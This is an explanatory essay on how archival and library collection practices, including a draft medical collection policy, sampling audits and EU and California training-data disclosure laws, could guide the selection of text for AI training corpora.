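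## What would a collection policy for a training corpus say, and who would apply it?

A project that draws on library collections inherits librarians' choices about what to include. Developers who start from the open web must make those choices themselves, and most publish little about why they kept some pages and dropped others. In *Libraries, AI and Training Collections*, Dempsey prefers the term "training collection" to "training data" because "data" hides the discretion involved in collecting it. A written policy would record how developers use that discretion.

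### Proposals from archives

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, made an early and influential case for borrowing from the professions that collect documents. They place data collection on a scale. At one end, developers crawl whatever is available, and at the other, curators collect for a stated purpose. Their example of the second approach is the Hoover Archives at Stanford University, which decides what to keep at four levels:

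1. A mission statement sets out which subjects matter.
2. A collection development policy covers what the archive collects, what it leaves out and where to look for sources.
3. Curators appraise each group of sources, asking whether it fits the mission, how rare and authentic it is, and what value it will have for future generations.
4. Staff index the individual folders and documents, and may discard some as private or irrelevant.

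Committees are responsible for the first two levels, and professional curators and processors handle the others. Archives also keep records of these decisions, so that later users can find out why a collection looks the way it does.

Jo and Gebru then wrote a sample mission statement for WebText, the corpus that OpenAI built from pages linked on Reddit. It limits the corpus to experiments with language models and excludes commercial use. It also states that the builders hardly intervened beyond counting votes and removing Wikipedia links. A second statement describes a companion corpus of everyday American English from people who seldom write online. Staff would record interviews and oral histories in rural and immigrant communities.

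The first statement would take almost no effort to write, but the second would be hard to carry out at today's scale. An hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, so filling 1% of a 6-trillion-token corpus would take five million hours of recordings. Jo and Gebru accept that cost and scale limit their proposal, and suggest that institutions share the work through consortia, as libraries do.

*An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats existing corpora as informal archives. It compares filtering to appraisal, the archivist's term for judging whether a document is worth keeping, and argues that every filter reflects somebody's values. The builders of C4, for example, dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". Later research found that the filter left a lot of harmful language in the corpus and removed a disproportionate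 amount of text that mentions sexual minorities or is written in African American English. The builders of the Pile mostly documented toxic language instead of removing it.

Desai and colleagues want corpus builders to publish their reasons for including and excluding text, along with finding aids (guides to locating material in an archive). Some of this already exists. The public can search ROOTS, a 59-language corpus that more than 1,000 researchers worked on. The builders of Dolma invite people to request the removal of personal information.

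### Where archives differ from libraries

Libraries mostly hold published works that exist in many copies. Librarians judge these works one at a time and arrange them by subject. Archives mostly hold records that people and organisations produced in the course of their lives and work, often in a single copy. Archivists keep each creator's records together and in their original order, since a letter may make sense only beside the letter it answers. They call this the principle of provenance, and it covers much more than the origin of a single document.

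One criticism of Jo and Gebru's proposal is that it borrows the procedures of archives but neglects this principle. The same criticism applies to AI research on provenance. For example, *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) deals with tracing authenticity, verifying consent and avoiding copyright infringement. Researchers in this area tend to look for one creator who holds the legal rights to a text.

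Archivists now take a broader view of provenance. The provenance of a fur trader's 1802 birchbark journal includes the Aboriginal communities who wrote on bark before him, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who published it in 1999. By the same reasoning, the provenance of a Reddit post includes the people who replied to it, the moderators who left it up, and the software that crawled it and extracted its text. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026), Frances Corry argues that archives could in turn learn from how AI researchers document their datasets.

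A corpus resembles an archive in that its builders collect billions of pages, most of which no editor has checked. But an archivist can keep a letter containing a false medical claim as evidence of what its writer believed, while a model trained on the letter may repeat the claim to someone who is ill. The librarians' criteria therefore suit choosing which medical text to include. Archival practice is the better guide to recording where the text came from and to judging documents in groups, which is the only practical way to judge most of them.

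### A draft policy for medicine

The policy below is an invented illustration. No developer has adopted it, and its thresholds are guesses that a team would need to test.

*Guidelines for a Collection Development Policy, using the Conspectus model* lists the usual parts of a library's policy, including subject profiles, indicators of depth, methods of evaluation and a timetable for revision. The draft also has an appeal procedure and a removal log.

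Its purpose clause would read: "This part of the corpus is for training a general-purpose model. The public will ask the model about symptoms and treatments, and clinicians and historians will also use it. This part of the corpus does not replace a search for current doses."

#### How deeply to collect

The Conspectus is a scale for how thoroughly a library collects each subject. The Research Libraries Group developed it so that research libraries could compare their collections. Libraries gave each of more than 5,000 subject ranges one level for what they already held and another for what they were buying. The group stopped updating the scale in 1997, but the Library of Congress reviewed the levels after 2015 and kept them in its policies, according to its *Collecting Levels*. *Collecting Levels* describes them as aspirational, since budgets and staff may fall short.

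| Level | What a library collects | Subjects at this level in the draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, out of scope | Nothing on purpose | Records of identifiable patients |
| 1, minimal | Little beyond very basic works | Remedies that failed in trials |
| 2, basic information | Up-to-date works that introduce the subject | Hospital administration |
| 3, instructional support | Enough for undergraduate and most graduate teaching | Nutrition and fitness |
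| 4, research | Sources for dissertations and independent research, including older material | Diagnosis, treatment, drugs, and patients' accounts of illness |
| 5, comprehensive | As far as possible, every significant work in a limited field | Drug safety warnings and retraction notices |

A corpus builder could use a subject's level to decide how hard to search for text on it and how often to repeat that text in training. The builder could also find gaps by comparing the intended level with what a crawl supplied. Safety warnings are at level 5 because there are few of them and missing one could be dangerous.

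The level also affects what happens to old editions. Under Valdosta State University's *Collection Level Descriptions*, librarians withdraw superseded editions at level 1, while the Library of Congress keeps older material at level 4 for historical research.

#### Tests and thresholds

Each criterion needs a signal that software can measure across millions of pages.

| Criterion | Signal | A page passes if |
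|---|---|---|
| Authority | A list of health agencies, medical societies and journals that clinicians maintain | Its site is on the list |
| Currency | Date of writing, and the publisher's list of newer editions | It is under 3 years old for drug guides or 5 for other clinical advice, and nothing has replaced it |
| Reliability | A drug database and the public list of retractions | It contradicts neither |
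| Clarity | A quality classifier | It scores above the lowest tenth of medical pages |
| Privacy | Software that finds names and contact details | It identifies no patient |
| Responsibility | A named author or editor, and a detector run on a sample of the site | It names someone, or the detector flags under half of the sample |

Four rules turn the results into decisions:

1. A page that fails no more than one test goes in, with a label that gives its source and date.
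2. A page that fails two tests goes in only if the corpus has fewer than 100 similar pages. A page that fails three or more stays out.
3. For subjects at levels 4 and 5, builders keep superseded and retracted works and put a notice in front of them.
4. If a page contradicts the drug database or identifies a patient, a person decides.

#### Review, appeals and removals

The clinicians would review their list of sources every six months, and the whole team would review the thresholds once a year. Anyone could appeal, including a site's owner, a patient whose words are in the corpus, and a doctor who thinks a good source is missing. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision would answer within 30 days, and a panel of a clinician, a librarian and a patients' representative would hear any further appeal. A successful appeal would take effect in the next version of the corpus.

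The removal log would record each document's address, a digital fingerprint of its text, the date, the rule applied, the person who decided, and the versions of the corpus that had included it. It would also list the models trained on those versions, because deleting a document does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

### Three documents

The following three documents are hypothetical. The first is a national medical society's 2016 guideline on high blood pressure, which the society replaced in 2023. The second is a thread on a patients' forum in which forty people describe coming off an antidepressant. The third is a clear, well-organised page from last month that warns about an interaction between a newly approved drug and a common painkiller. It has no named author, and its site has only three pages.

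| Test | Old guideline | Forum thread | New page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Currency | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reliability | Fail: one dose is now considered too high | Fail: one post recommends stopping abruptly | Unknown: the drug is not yet in the database |
| Clarity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Privacy | Pass | Fail: one person gives her name and town | Pass |
| Responsibility | Pass | Pass | Unknown: too few pages to sample |
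| Similar pages in the corpus | Thousands | 40 | 3 |

The guideline fails two tests and has thousands of similar pages, so the second rule excludes it, but the third rule keeps it for historians. A clinician has to decide how dangerous the old dose is. If a notice with the date and the replacement seems enough, the builders include the guideline once and the 2023 edition several times. If the dose could kill someone, the clinician might remove the dosage table, keep the rest and record the cut in the log.

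The thread fails three tests, which would normally exclude it, but the policy calls for patients' accounts at research level because journals seldom describe what withdrawal feels like from day to day. Deleting the dangerous post would make several replies unintelligible, including those that warn against its advice. An archivist would keep the thread whole and in order, and here that is probably also the safer choice. The reviewers should remove the name and town. They must still decide whether people who wrote for fellow patients would accept this use of their words. Desai and colleagues point out that text can be publicly available even if its writer didn't intend it for the public, so someone should ask the forum's moderators.

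The rules don't say whether an unknown result counts as a failure, and the decision on the new page depends on this. If it doesn't count, the page has failed only one test and is included. If it does, the page has failed three and is excluded, as almost every early report about a new drug would be, including the correct ones. A pharmacist could check whether the regulator has published the same warning. If so, the builders should collect the regulator's document and can leave out the page. If not, they could defer the page to the next review. The delay would matter little because a model takes months to reach users anyway.

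### Who would do the work

In *The Librarian Skillset and the Needs of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harper and Groth compared the American Library Association's lists of professional skills with a guide to the skills needed for AI. They matched skills on the lists to three of the guide's five areas (responsible use, the limitations of data, and data analysis). They found no clear match for the other two, machine learning and symbolic AI, which works by explicit logical rules, but some library-school courses touch on both. Hugging Face advertised for a "Machine Learning Librarian" in 2022, but most AI jobs for librarians since then have been research-support jobs at universities. A medical policy would also need clinicians to judge the facts and engineers to build the signals.

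Ten such specialists, each reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, could together read about 400 million tokens a year, or 0.005% of the web text available for Dolma 3.

They would cover more by judging whole sites. At 20 minutes each, they could assess 60,000 sites a year, or 0.15% of the 40.8 million hosts in the June 2026 crawl. If they started with the largest, they would cover a much higher share of the text. As a rough model, suppose that the second-largest site has half as much text as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. The share of all text on the *k* largest of *N* sites is then

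(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

For 60,000 of 40.8 million sites, this comes to 64%. Real crawls may be less concentrated in the largest sites, and some of those sites are platforms with millions of authors, where one decision about the whole site would mean little. The estimate still suggests that a small team could make a considered decision about the source of a large part of a corpus, though it would have read almost none of the text.

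Reviewing cases like the three above one by one would overwhelm the team. If 5% of Dolma 3's 9.7 billion documents were medical and the rules sent 1% of those to a person, reviewers would face almost five million cases. At ten minutes each, that is about 400 years of full-time work. The reviewers would have to treat each decision as a precedent, so that one ruling covered all threads on a forum and another covered all of a society's old guidelines.

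#### Sampling and audits

Specialists can also check the filters by reviewing a random sample of their decisions. If a share *p* of the sampled decisions is wrong, the margin of error for a sample of *n* pages is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If specialists review 1,000 excluded pages and think 10% should have been included, the share among all excluded pages is probably between 8% and 12%, whether the filter excluded a million pages or a billion. The review would take one person about a month.

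Sampling is much less effective for rare dangers. If a random sample of *n* pages contains no dangerous ones, reviewers can be 95% confident that such pages make up less than about 3/*n* of the total. Finding none in 3,000 pages would therefore put the share below about 0.1%. Alber and colleagues found that planted medical falsehoods did harm at a share of 0.001%. To show that the share is below that level, reviewers would have to check 300,000 pages and find nothing, which would take one person 25 years. Audits would do more good if they concentrated on pages that give doses.

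A shared list of assessed medical sites would spare every developer from repeating this work. Libraries already split the cost of journals and catalogues. But Jo and Gebru note that companies may not want to share proprietary data. Dempsey sees a collective-action problem even among libraries, because many people may want a shared resource that none can easily build alone.

### Bias, disagreement and benchmarks

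Handing selection to professionals would also bring in their biases. In 1957 the sociologist Marjorie Fiske published interviews with 204 school and public librarians and administrators in California. Almost two thirds of those who selected books said they might decide not to buy a book because it or its author was controversial. Harmeyer's *Potential Collection Development Bias* describes these interviews and a later test of what Californian libraries held.

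Harmeyer chose eight books about abortion and had ten judges, five from each side of the debate, rate their positions. A shared catalogue recorded 580 copies or editions of the books in the state's academic and public libraries in late 1992. The libraries were about three times as likely to hold the pro-choice books as the pro-life ones. At religious colleges, the pro-life books were slightly more common. Eight books are a small sample, and librarians may have followed reviewers, since earlier research found that books with more reviews end up in more libraries.

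A much larger study suggests local politics matters too. Kirsten Slungaard Mumma searched the catalogues of 6,631 American school libraries and summarised the results in Brookings' *Politics and school libraries*. Libraries in conservative areas had fewer books on LGBTQ+ subjects, racism and abortion, and more Christian fiction. Among high schools with similar libraries, a one-standard-deviation rise in local conservatism lowered the chance of finding a given LGBTQ+ title by 4 percentage points, or about 13%. Most libraries still had at least some of the controversial books.

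Outside pressure may also change what librarians buy. In districts where people had challenged books the year before, libraries were about half as likely to have a given new LGBTQ+ title. Only 82 of the schools were in such districts, and Mumma calls the evidence suggestive. In a smaller study, the Cato Institute found possible liberal bias in school libraries, but warned that its list might have missed conservative books that would have balanced the others.

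These findings are a good reason to have several people with different views apply a policy and to record the reasons for each decision. They are a weaker reason to prefer automatic filters, which have their own biases. Researchers could measure the librarians' bias because libraries publish their catalogues, but nobody outside the company that holds a closed corpus can check it for bias in the same way.

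Specialists will also disagree about individual documents. The volunteers who judged web pages for *DataComp-LM* disagreed almost three times in ten. Two reviewers could assess part of each sample without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree about forum threads, the rule for those threads is probably unclear and needs rewriting.

Commercial incentives are a harder problem. Desai and colleagues observe that builders appraise text mainly by how much it improves a model's test results. A careful policy may not improve them, and selecting medical pages by label alone did not in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. A developer could add tests of what the policy protects, such as recognising that a guideline is out of date or describing a side effect that patients report more often than journals do. Without such tests or outside pressure, a company would probably adopt only the parts of a policy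 that did not lower its models' scores.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union already applies some outside pressure. Under its AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes three sections:

- general information about the provider, the model, and the types and amounts of data
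- the sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data
- aspects of processing that affect people's legal rights, such as copyright and the removal of illegal content.

For scraped text, providers must name their crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must update the summary every six months if they train the model on further data, or sooner after a significant change. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

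Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, before the EU could impose fines. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller projects and a similar document from Microsoft, and assessed all five against 242 measures. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, which the company did not present as the required summary, scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows the relevant privacy laws. The scores measure how fully and clearly each document answers the template's questions, but the researchers could not check the answers against the data.

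The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Its central requirement, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), is a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, these include the data's general sources, its approximate size and how it serves the system's intended purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their disclosures, but xAI sued, arguing among other things that the information is a trade secret. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit appeals court. In July 2026, the Knight Institute supported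 the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that users need this information to make informed decisions. In its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the campaign group CAIDP expected a ruling by the end of the year.

The statement of purpose that California requires is close to a mission statement, and the list of domains that the EU requires is a partial catalogue. Both laws require developers to describe data they have already used, whereas a collection policy sets out in advance what they should look for. Neither law requires developers to publish the thresholds by which they kept or dropped pages, hear appeals against those decisions or keep a public log of removals. Outsiders could still use the domain lists to repeat Harmeyer's test on a corpus. They could choose well-known sites on each side of a medical controversy, have judges from both sides rate them,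 and count how many sites from each side a developer had scraped.
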